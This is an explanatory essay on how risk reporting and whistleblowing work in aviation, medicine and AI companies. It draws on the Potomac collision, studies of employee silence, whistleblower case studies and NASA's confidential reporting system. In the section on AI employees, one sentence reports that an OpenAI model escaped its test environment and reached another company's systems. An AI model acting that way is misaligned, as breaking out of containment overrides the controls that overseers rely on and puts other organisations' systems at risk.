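# What makes risk reporting work in high-stakes technology: accountability, individual authority and the evidence

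## What is a risk-reporting system, and who answers to whom in it?

A risk-reporting system carries information about danger from the people who notice it to people who can act on it. Aviation, rail, nuclear power and medicine have run such systems for decades. The reporter is the person or organisation that makes a report, and the recipient is whoever receives it and must decide what to do with it. A report usually concerns an incident, which is an event that caused harm or could have. An incident that could have caused harm but did not is called a near miss. Some reports instead concern a hazard, which is a dangerous condition that has not yet led to an incident.

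AI companies are new to risk reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's SB 53, which regulates companies that train the most capable AI models, came into force in January 2026. Most evidence on how reporting works or fails therefore comes from older industries.

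### The path of one concern

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, presented the findings to Congress as chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents. The helicopter was following an official route down the river, and the jet had just turned onto its final approach. Long before the collision, people who worked in that airspace had warned that helicopters and landing airplanes came too close to each other.

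Several people have to act on a concern like this. Someone notices the danger and reports it, someone receives the report, someone investigates, someone with authority decides what to do, someone carries out the remedy, and the reporter learns the outcome.

Reporting at Reagan National worked in part. Controllers in the airport tower had repeatedly raised the lack of separation between aircraft with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control and regulates the airlines, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). But the Army had no flight data monitoring programme for helicopters near major airports and took only a limited part in safety reporting systems, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Its own safety processes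 also failed to identify the hazard.

The FAA had reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, yet the NTSB's chair told reporters that her agency was the first to draw attention to them. The Daily Record's *Fatal midair collision in DC result of ‘multitude of errors’, NTSB says* (2026) reports more than 15,000 separation incidents near the airport since 2021. An agency can receive thousands of reports and still fail to investigate them if no official compares similar ones. A second check also failed, as the FAA was supposed to evaluate its helicopter routes every year but gave the NTSB no evidence that it had done so recently.

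The FAA also did not act on a recommendation, prompted by a near miss in 2013, to move helicopter traffic away from the airport. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB lists this failure to act on recommendations along with the failure to review the available data and the placement of the helicopter route.

So the concern never led to a remedy. Even when a concern does, the remedy may be poor. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, notes that people have little time to compare solutions straight after an incident and sometimes settle for a weaker measure. Replying to the reporter is easy to neglect because the hazard can be removed without a reply. But a controller who hears nothing cannot tell whether the report was considered and rejected or lost, and cannot correct a recipient who misunderstood the problem.

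Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, offer a way of thinking about how these losses add up. They divide the path inside an organisation into eleven steps, from reporting and registering an incident to evaluating the remedy, and group them into four stages: investigating, planning, intervening and evaluating. Each stage needs the output of the one before. They therefore multiply the proportions of the stages that an organisation performs correctly, and call the result its learning potential:

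L = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Under this formula, an organisation that gets 80% of each of the four stages right learns 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of what it could have. Drupsteen and her co-authors surveyed Dutch safety professionals about the steps, analysed 303 complete responses from seven sectors, and found that organisations made limited use of their learning potential, especially at the evaluation stage. The survey illustrates compounding loss better than it measures it, because respondents were judging their own employers and the formula multiplies the stage scores, so the total can only fall from one stage to the next. The eleven steps do not include a reply to the person who made the report.

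### Four kinds of system

People use "reporting" for at least four arrangements that differ in who speaks and to whom.

Under mandatory incident notification, the law requires an organisation to tell a government agency about certain events, generally serious ones. American hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA. Because the organisation does the reporting, what a nurse or mechanic saw reaches the agency only if it passes up through the employer. These duties can produce most of the reports a regulator receives. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database.

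Voluntary near-miss reporting invites individual workers to describe events that did no harm. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on the FAA's behalf and which has received over two million reports since 1975. The main argument for such reporting is that it gives an industry far more cases to study than disasters alone, because serious harm is rare. Wei and Heim quote one estimate that near misses in healthcare may be up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events.

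An internal channel is a route for raising concerns inside the reporter's own organisation, such as a safety officer, a hotline or a board committee. It is often the most direct way to reach someone who can fix the problem, but that person may also have created it. Workers may report less internally when a government mandate requires the organisation to pass on reports with names attached, because they fear being identified.

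Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Within the organisation it overlaps with the internal channel, but it is distinct when the insider goes to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing systems out of their study because these often serve legal compliance and mostly collect information that isn't about incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, also treats whistleblowing and adverse event reporting separately. It recommends whistleblower protection to make what AI developers do more transparent, and adverse event reporting to monitor harm after a model's release.

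The separation makes sense for drafting rules, though a single danger can require several of these routes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that mandatory, voluntary and public reporting are each inadequate alone. In healthcare, for instance, relying on voluntary reports left some incidents unreported and produced data that nobody could compare. CSET recommends using all three, with an independent external body receiving the reports and another independent body investigating major incidents.

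The Washington collision supports the point about independence. The FAA had placed the helicopter route, so anyone who complained to the agency about the route was challenging its own decision. More generally, Wei and Heim write that a regulator may avoid soliciting reports that could damage its reputation, and that an agency without regulatory powers has less reason to do so.

Each kind of system also needs a rule about who may know the reporter's name. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and keeps the identity from others, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know. A confidential reporter has to trust the recipient, but the recipient can call back with questions and later explain the outcome. Anonymous reporting requires less trust, but it can make follow-up investigation difficult or impossible, and some workers still fear exposure because the details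 of an event may identify the only person who was there. Wei and Heim put "de-identified" reports in the same category as anonymous ones. But if the recipient reads the name and then deletes it, the report was confidential, and the reporter had to rely on the recipient to keep its word.

### Accountability, and three obligations

People often use "accountability" to praise an organisation that behaves well. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, which is the sense that matters here. The standard definition of the mechanism, from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct,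 and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens holds that accountability requires possible consequences for the actor, who is otherwise merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because forums sometimes reward actors, and an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress. The consequences may also come from a third party, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Publishing information does not meet his definition on its own, since no particular forum need scrutinize it.

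A reporting system contains two such relations, which run in opposite directions. The worker answers to the employer for the mistake that the report may reveal, while the recipient answers, or ought to answer, to somebody for what it did with the report. An organisation can have thorough procedures for disciplining workers and none for holding the recipient to account. The tower controllers could tell the FAA about the helicopters, but that did not make the FAA answerable to them.

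After the crash, the NTSB did act as a forum, since it could question and judge the FAA. It has no regulatory authority, so other bodies had to impose any consequences, much as with Bovens's ombudsmen. The FAA also did not always answer its questions. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that when investigators asked for more detailed data from a federal database on collision risks, the FAA's air traffic arm declined, citing concerns about duplicated work.

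*An Interactionist View of Accountability* and Bovens agree that accountability of this kind comes mostly after the event. It has preventive value because an official who expects to explain next year why a report went unanswered has a reason to answer it now. This works only if people can identify the responsible official. That is difficult because so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls "the problem of many hands". A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to their own part. Bovens considers the last of these, individual accountability, the fairest, though it requires the most knowledge of who did what.

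Risk reporting involves three separate obligations. The reporter has a duty to speak, which a law may impose on a company or a professional code on an engineer. The recipient has a duty to act, which means assessing the report and reaching a decision. That decision can be a refusal if the recipient can justify it. The organisation is legally liable for harm that has already happened.

In Washington, controllers raised concerns, the FAA did not act, and the Justice Department later admitted that the government was liable for the crash. Such an admission affects compensation, but it does not establish which official should have reviewed the route, or by what date. Liability can also undermine the duty to report risks, because firms that expect litigation sometimes keep fewer records of what went wrong.

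Writers on AI policy have often been vague about the duty to act on reports. Wei and Heim examined 30 articles that discuss AI incident reporting, and 14 did not mention what would happen after a report came in.

### Seven design choices

To compare reporting systems, Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical American industries and derived seven dimensions on which anyone designing such a system has to make a choice.

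| Dimension | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability for harm | Companies report data breaches to state attorneys general (accountability) |
| Who reports to whom | Users, the public, third parties, employees, companies or governments, to various recipients | Third parties report pesticide illness to a California state agency |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | The EU AI Act puts safety and rights incidents under one duty |
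| Closeness to harm | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | A platform removes an AI-made political deepfake before it spreads (near miss) |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Hospitals must report severe incidents |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous or de-identified | NASA removes identities from aviation reports |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | The International Atomic Energy Agency shares nuclear incident reports among governments |

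The "situation" in the fourth row is a hazard in a setting where it can do harm. The Washington case went through the whole sequence. The hazard was a helicopter route close to an approach path, and daily traffic on both created the situation. A near miss followed in 2013 and a collision in 2025.

The choices constrain one another. A system meant for learning will struggle to collect reports if the agency that receives them can fine the reporter, which is why Wei and Heim find few systems that pursue both learning and accountability. Their framework describes how systems differ but does not rank them by results. They did not fully assess costs and benefits, and their cases are American. The last dimension covers what a recipient may do with a report but not whether the recipient must act, and it does not include replying to the reporter among the possible actions.

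### Hazards found, hazards fixed, harm avoided

A reporting system can reveal hazards, get them fixed, or prevent harm, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, but that figure doesn't measure how many collisions the reports prevented. At Reagan National, the close calls were on file, but the route stayed open.

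The absence of harm is also poor evidence of safety. More than eleven years passed between the 2013 near miss and the collision, and in 2024 anyone who judged the route by its deaths would have called it safe. Drupsteen and colleagues explain that near misses and accidents have similar causes and differ in whether some defence happened to hold. Their evaluation stage checks separately whether the organisation carried out its planned action and whether the action worked, because an organisation can complete every item on its list without reducing the danger.

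## Why do people who notice a danger keep quiet?

A person who notices a danger at work has to decide whether to report it, and often has something to lose by doing so. The loss may come from retaliation, which is harm that others do to someone for having reported, such as dismissal, demotion or isolation. One can set out the decision as an inequality. A person speaks when

p × V > q × C + e

Here p is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, V is the value the person places on preventing the harm, q is the chance of retaliation, C is how much the person would lose from it, and e is the effort of making the report. All of these are the person's own estimates, so an engineer who wrongly believes that managers ignore safety reports will behave just like one who is right.

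Suppose an engineer values preventing a failure at 100 points. On the same scale, she counts losing her job as a loss of 60 points and writing the report as a loss of 3. If she thinks she has a 25% chance of being dismissed for reporting, her expected loss is 0.25 × 60 + 3 = 18 points, so she speaks up only if she thinks her report has a better than 18% chance of preventing the failure. The table varies her estimates, and all the numbers are invented.

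| Situation | p | q | p × V | q × C + e | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers act on few reports; dismissal possible | 10% | 25% | 10 | 18 | Silent |
| Managers act on few reports; dismissal impossible | 10% | 0% | 10 | 3 | Speaks |
| Managers act on almost no reports; dismissal impossible | 2% | 0% | 2 | 3 | Silent |
| Managers act on many reports; dismissal possible | 30% | 25% | 30 | 18 | Speaks |

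When managers act on almost no reports, the engineer keeps quiet even if nobody can harm her, because a report isn't worth the small effort of writing it. Protection from retaliation won't get anyone to report if they put p, the chance that managers will act, below e/V, which is 3% here. When managers act on many reports, she speaks up even though her employer is as likely to fire her as before. Controllers at Reagan National complained repeatedly about the helicopters and the route stayed open, which gave anyone who worked there a reason to lower their estimate of p.

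The estimate also covers only the difference one person's report makes. If ten mechanics have seen the same crack in a wing, each may expect another to report it, and if all ten reason this way, nobody reports it.

### Fear and futility

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems, and looked for the cause mainly in their managers. People dislike negative feedback, and managers find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Some managers also believe that employees are self-interested, that those at the top know best, or that disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organisation. Managers therefore seldom ask for criticism, and they attribute employees' objections to self-interest or misunderstanding.

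Employees then discuss what they have seen. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account of the theory, describes an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may conclude that management punished the dissent, whether or not it did, and the story spreads. Similarly, a few ignored suggestions can persuade people that management ignores all of them. Employees end up overestimating q and underestimating p, and both errors favour silence. Managers may take the silence for agreement and see nothing to correct.

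This theory builds on earlier research, and the two articles did not test it. Morrison and Milliken do cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for business degrees. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Interviewees could give more than one reason for keeping quiet. Of the interviewees, 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging their relationships at work, and 25% thought speaking up would make no difference. Another 22.5% feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% worried about hurting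 somebody else.

Futility was about as common a reason as fear of outright punishment. Fear of how colleagues would react was more common than either, and it is hard to write a rule against such reactions. Milliken and her co-authors suggest that a labelled employee loses colleagues' trust, then their cooperation, and eventually the ability to do the job well. If they are right, speaking up also lowers p for the next occasion, and someone who has complained about a minor hazard may find it harder to be heard about a serious one.

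The interviews also show how employees learn to keep quiet. Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 said colleagues knew of the same problem and were equally reluctant to raise it. Several had seen what happened to someone else who spoke up.

Milliken and colleagues liken the decision to an expected-utility calculation, which the inequality expresses, but add that this leaves out emotion. Frightened people more readily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger of speaking. The study drew on students in four classes at one university, and the subject they most often avoided raising was the poor performance of a colleague or boss. We can't infer from it how often people withhold warnings about physical danger.

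### Thirty people who spoke

Some people do speak up, despite serious personal consequences. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what moved them to do so. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases from 1970 onwards at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project in Washington and the other by Wikipedia. They usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields of data. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Many results are ranges because the sources left some questions unanswered. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a no, and the higher figure counts it as a yes.

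At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied (87%) appeared to act at least partly for moral reasons, and the evidence on the other four was unclear. Few had only one motive. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive, although only four had used a legal process that could have paid them. Because whistleblowers have an interest in presenting themselves as selfless, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case before assigning motives.

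Fear of retaliation deterred people from reporting in 43–83% of cases, doubt that anyone would act on the report in 40–83%, and social pressure in 47–77%. These ranges are too wide to rank the three deterrents, but they suggest that fear of retaliation is not the only one that matters.

The fear was often justified. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57%, though it helped the careers of 17–30%. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

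At least 90% of the sample were insiders at the organisation they reported. Half made their first report to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders in the industry, describes a similar path for six named AI and technology whistleblowers, who all tried internal channels before going elsewhere.

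All 30 of Beri and Baker's subjects were well known and had got their reports through, so the sample contains nobody who kept quiet. The study therefore cannot rule out that 87% of silent colleagues were just as troubled morally, in which case moral motives would not explain who speaks. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found it too sparse and imprecise to release.

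Fame could distort the retaliation figure in either direction. A dismissal makes a better news story than a manager thanking an employee, which would push the figure up. But if a company frightened an employee into dropping the matter, the case would not become famous, which would push the figure down. The anonymity figure is probably too low, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because an anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become famous.

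Similarly, the movement towards outside recipients doesn't show that internal reports usually fail. When an internal report works, someone fixes the problem and journalists rarely hear of it, so the sample consists largely of people whose employers did not respond. Beri and Baker point out that Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) found the same movement in research without a bias towards famous cases. This makes the sequence more credible, but it is little evidence of how many reporters never needed to take the next step.

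The sample of thirty is also small. Even if it were perfectly representative, a retaliation rate of 57% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 75%. Only a fifth of the cases concerned safety violations, and fraud was slightly more common.

### What AI employees stand to lose

Evidence about AI companies is thinner. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked for reasons, 42% feared that the industry would blacklist them and 40% feared losing their ownership stake in the company. The 82% deserves caution because Movchan is a commercial agency. The question also mixed danger with doubts about whether a product works, and because it asked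 about silence due to professional risk, it was poorly suited to finding people who kept quiet only because they thought speaking up was pointless.

AIWI's *AI Companies* draws on interviews and an anonymous survey of insiders, and reports that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting procedures. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the procedure was a trap. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." AIWI campaigns for better protection and gives no percentages, so its material shows that some employees hold these beliefs but not how many.

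The best-documented pressure on AI staff is the threat of losing money unless they promise to keep quiet. In 2024 Vox described an exit agreement that forbade former OpenAI employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to the report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. One such agreement made the employee's right to keep equity depend on the agreement remaining in effect.

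Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. That is an unusually large C, and he accepted the risk only to stay free to criticise the company later. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Its chief executive said that the company had never enforced the provision and that he had been unaware of it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). But a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. A departing employee had to estimate q from the wording, and colleagues who had signed were not free to discuss it.

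In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

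- not to prohibit criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former AI company employees, accepts that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Its four principles would mostly make retaliation less likely and less harmful. Access to a regulator might also make a report more likely to have an effect, but none of the principles would require the recipient to answer. Six people signed the letter anonymously, including all four who still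 worked at OpenAI.

Hilton and colleagues also objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Unlike an employee reporting a false invoice, one who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak is making a forecast and may have no broken law to cite. This makes retaliation harder to contest, gives whoever receives the report an easy reason to do nothing, and leaves the employee less sure of being right. In Beri and Baker's sample, by contrast, at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which was usually already under way.

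Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model could escape its test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as one did in July 2026. They argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected the employee for warning the government. A federal bill to protect disclosures about such dangers was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

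Dismissal is also more damaging when there are few other places to work. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a specialist who becomes unwelcome at one may worry about being unwelcome at the rest. Beri and Baker call the industry "relatively tight-knit" and expect this to worsen the social consequences of reporting. They also note that AI whistleblowers may be giving up lucrative careers. An employee's decision depends more on whether they think companies share blacklists than on whether companies do.

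Employees form that opinion partly by watching what happens to colleagues. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." They dispute this. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treat the October dismissals as a warning about self-regulation, though they write as advocates for whistleblowers. The public accounts do not establish that either case was retaliation. Most colleagues cannot tell either, and if Morrison and Milliken are right about the missed promotion, many will assume that both were.

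Many people in a company can share a concern without voicing it publicly. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", one employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Taken literally, the inequality predicts that people with such fears would speak publicly almost regardless of the personal consequences, because V is enormous. They may stay quiet partly because the harm depends on more than their own employer. A researcher who persuades one company to slow down may only let a rival take the lead, so p can be tiny even when the managers are sympathetic.

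Coxon's departure seems to have made others more willing to speak up. The Irish Times reports that some AI workers then began urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Someone who joins a public argument is less exposed than the person who began it, and can expect more attention. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November more than two dozen sources had spoken to Axios about the widening gap between AI's power and human control over it. Employees who doubt that their managers will listen may still think a journalist worth approaching, since press coverage made OpenAI back down over Kokotajlo's equity.

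## Why did confidential reporting work in aviation and falter elsewhere?

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others now send the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA, and many of them describe the reporter's own mistakes. The system makes reporting less risky by keeping the reporter's name from the FAA and often sparing the reporter a penalty. Other industries have copied it with mixed results, partly because the same protections are less useful to their workers or require more of their employers.

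### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, through cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared the crew for the approach without giving them a minimum altitude. The crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, and the plane hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of the airport. All 92 people aboard died.

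Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and discovered it only after landing. That January United had started an internal programme that let pilots report incidents anonymously, and the airline promised not to punish them. The crew reported the mistake through this programme. United then sent its pilots a notice explaining that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude, but TWA's pilots did not receive it.

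United contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower about its incident, so NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* is not quite right to describe it as "shared within company only". Afterwards, United believed that controllers would wait until a flight was about 30 miles out before clearing it for this approach, and would watch it on radar. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, but Flight 514 was later cleared about 44 miles out.

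TWA had also warned the FAA in July 1970 that pilots might misread a clearance that gave no altitude, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June. United had no way to tell other airlines what it had learned, and the FAA had heard about the problem but not resolved it. A national reporting system could help airlines share warnings much more easily than it could get the FAA to resolve the problems they reported.

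After the crash, witnesses testified that people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA responded in May 1975 with a reporting programme that offered a limited waiver of discipline. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that the programme received no reports in six months. The FAA could suspend the licences of the people it was asking to confess, and the pilots' union told the agency that someone else had to receive the reports.

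The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened in April 1976. It soon averaged about 400 reports a month.

This is the best evidence that the choice of recipient matters, since the FAA offered a waiver under both schemes. But the comparison is imperfect. Connell says the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on making the immunity "really strong". Some pilots may also have been waiting for NASA, since the agencies agreed on the handover about three months after the first programme began.

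### What happens to a report

Anyone can report to ASRS, online or on paper. The top of the form is an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's briefing describes what follows:

1. Staff stamp the report with the date and time.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how to handle it. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.
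3. If the report describes a hazard that someone needs to fix, they send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. Analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing.
6. A coded version enters a public database, and staff destroy the original.

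The public ASRS database often lists airports as "ZZZ". According to AOPA, it holds only about 7% of the reports ASRS receives.

A report to ASRS is confidential at first and later becomes anonymous even to NASA. Once analysts have returned the strip that identifies the reporter, nobody can force NASA to reveal the name, because NASA no longer has it. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

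Because of this protection, NASA cannot write to a reporter a year later to explain what came of the report. Reynard writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that when he directed ASRS, reporters got back the stamped strip within days, with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue of *Callback*, a newsletter of lessons from other people's reports. Reynard thought that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. The newsletter can persuade them that NASA uses reports, even if they never learn what happened to their own.

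By the end of 2023 ASRS had issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that marked closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found an error on a navigation chart and arranged to correct it. When pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert, ASRS sent an alert, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

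Reports have also contributed to broader changes. AOPA credits ASRS with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. AOPA also credits it with helping to establish that controllers should state an altitude when they clear a flight for an approach, information the crew of Flight 514 had needed.

NASA and AOPA selected these successes, so we can't tell from them how often an alert leads to a repair. ASRS cannot order repairs, and its analysts may not even contact other people to check a reporter's account, so the recipient of an alert still has to investigate the allegation. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for such systems, acknowledges that the reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. Reynard thinks it reasonable to assert that the system has saved lives, but concedes that nobody can document an accident that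 did not happen. Aviation has shown that confidential reporting can bring in millions of reports and get particular hazards fixed, but the number of crashes it has prevented is unknown.

### When the FAA waives a penalty

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity means the authorities cannot use the report against the person who made it. Transactional immunity means they will not penalise the person for the event, even if other evidence proves what happened.

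ASRS reporters get the first kind by regulation. Since 1979 the FAA has barred itself from using their reports, or anything derived from them, in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The second kind has more conditions. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all four of these hold:

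- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of aviation law during the five years before the event;
- the person can prove that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

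A pilot who fails any of these conditions loses the waiver. The stamped strip proves that the report was on time. AOPA's *nasa asrs reports* explains that a pilot can still qualify if the FAA already knows about the violation, for example because a controller has radioed the pilot to phone about a possible deviation.

ASRS also does not keep reports of crimes or accidents confidential. NASA sends them, with the reporter's name attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department (for crimes) or the NTSB (for accidents).

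A violation can also fail to count as "inadvertent" even if it was not deliberate. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot filed a report but still lost the waiver. A judge found that the pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, and the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld that finding.

The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters should have one at all. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and ASRS, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. AOPA's figures give him some support. About 42% of reports did not involve rule-breaking, so their writers had no penalty to avoid. The waiver may still have motivated many of the rest.

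### Airline, union and regulator together

The FAA's waiver binds only the FAA. An airline that learns of a pilot's mistake can still discipline the pilot, and ASRS cannot tell the airline to change its training. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) deals with both problems. An airline, its pilots' union and the FAA sign an agreement, and pilots report to a programme at their own airline. A committee with one member from each party decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what should follow, such as retraining the pilot or changing a procedure.

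ASAP thus includes the regulator in the committee that reviews reports, whereas ASRS was designed to keep the regulator out. Pilots accept this largely because their union is also on the committee, which cannot act against the union's vote. The committee also knows the airline's routes and procedures, and can arrange remedies that a national office could only suggest.

NASA's paper lists the weaknesses of such closed systems. Fear of lawsuits can distort an internal investigation, reporters may be less frank about colleagues, and a company may suppress information that makes it look bad. Other airlines also learn nothing unless the company passes its reports on, as was the case with United's programme in 1974. Most airlines with an ASAP now support sharing its data with ASRS.

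A reporting programme that needs three parties to agree can also collapse if one withdraws. The programme for pilots at American Airlines lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the union could not agree on its disciplinary terms. Those pilots could still report to NASA through ASRS, which does not need an airline's consent.

### A slip, a shortcut and a reckless act

The FAA's waiver and the ASAP committees both distinguish mistakes that deserve protection from conduct that does not. Under the general principle, known as just culture, an organisation punishes reckless or deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. People hide their errors when honest mistakes are punished, but if violations were also protected, people could avoid punishment for any conduct by reporting it.

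In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommends Neil Johnston's substitution test for deciding whether an act deserves punishment. Whoever is judging the act imagines someone with similar training and experience in the same circumstances, with only the information available at the time. If that substitute might well have done the same, punishing the individual makes little sense, because the next person in the job is likely to repeat the error.

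Suppose an airliner descends to 5,000 feet when the controller had assigned it 6,000. No other aircraft is near and nobody is hurt. This could happen in three ways.

| Version | What the pilot did | Would comparable pilots do the same? | Response under just culture | FAA waiver after a prompt report to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Entered 5,000 by mistake during a busy radio exchange | Some would | No punishment; improve the display or the procedure | Probably available |
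| Shortcut | Skipped the step in which the other pilot confirms the altitude, to save time | Many, if the airline tolerates it | Coaching; remove the reason for the shortcut | Uncertain |
| Recklessness | Kept descending after the other pilot warned that they were too low | No | Discipline | Unavailable |

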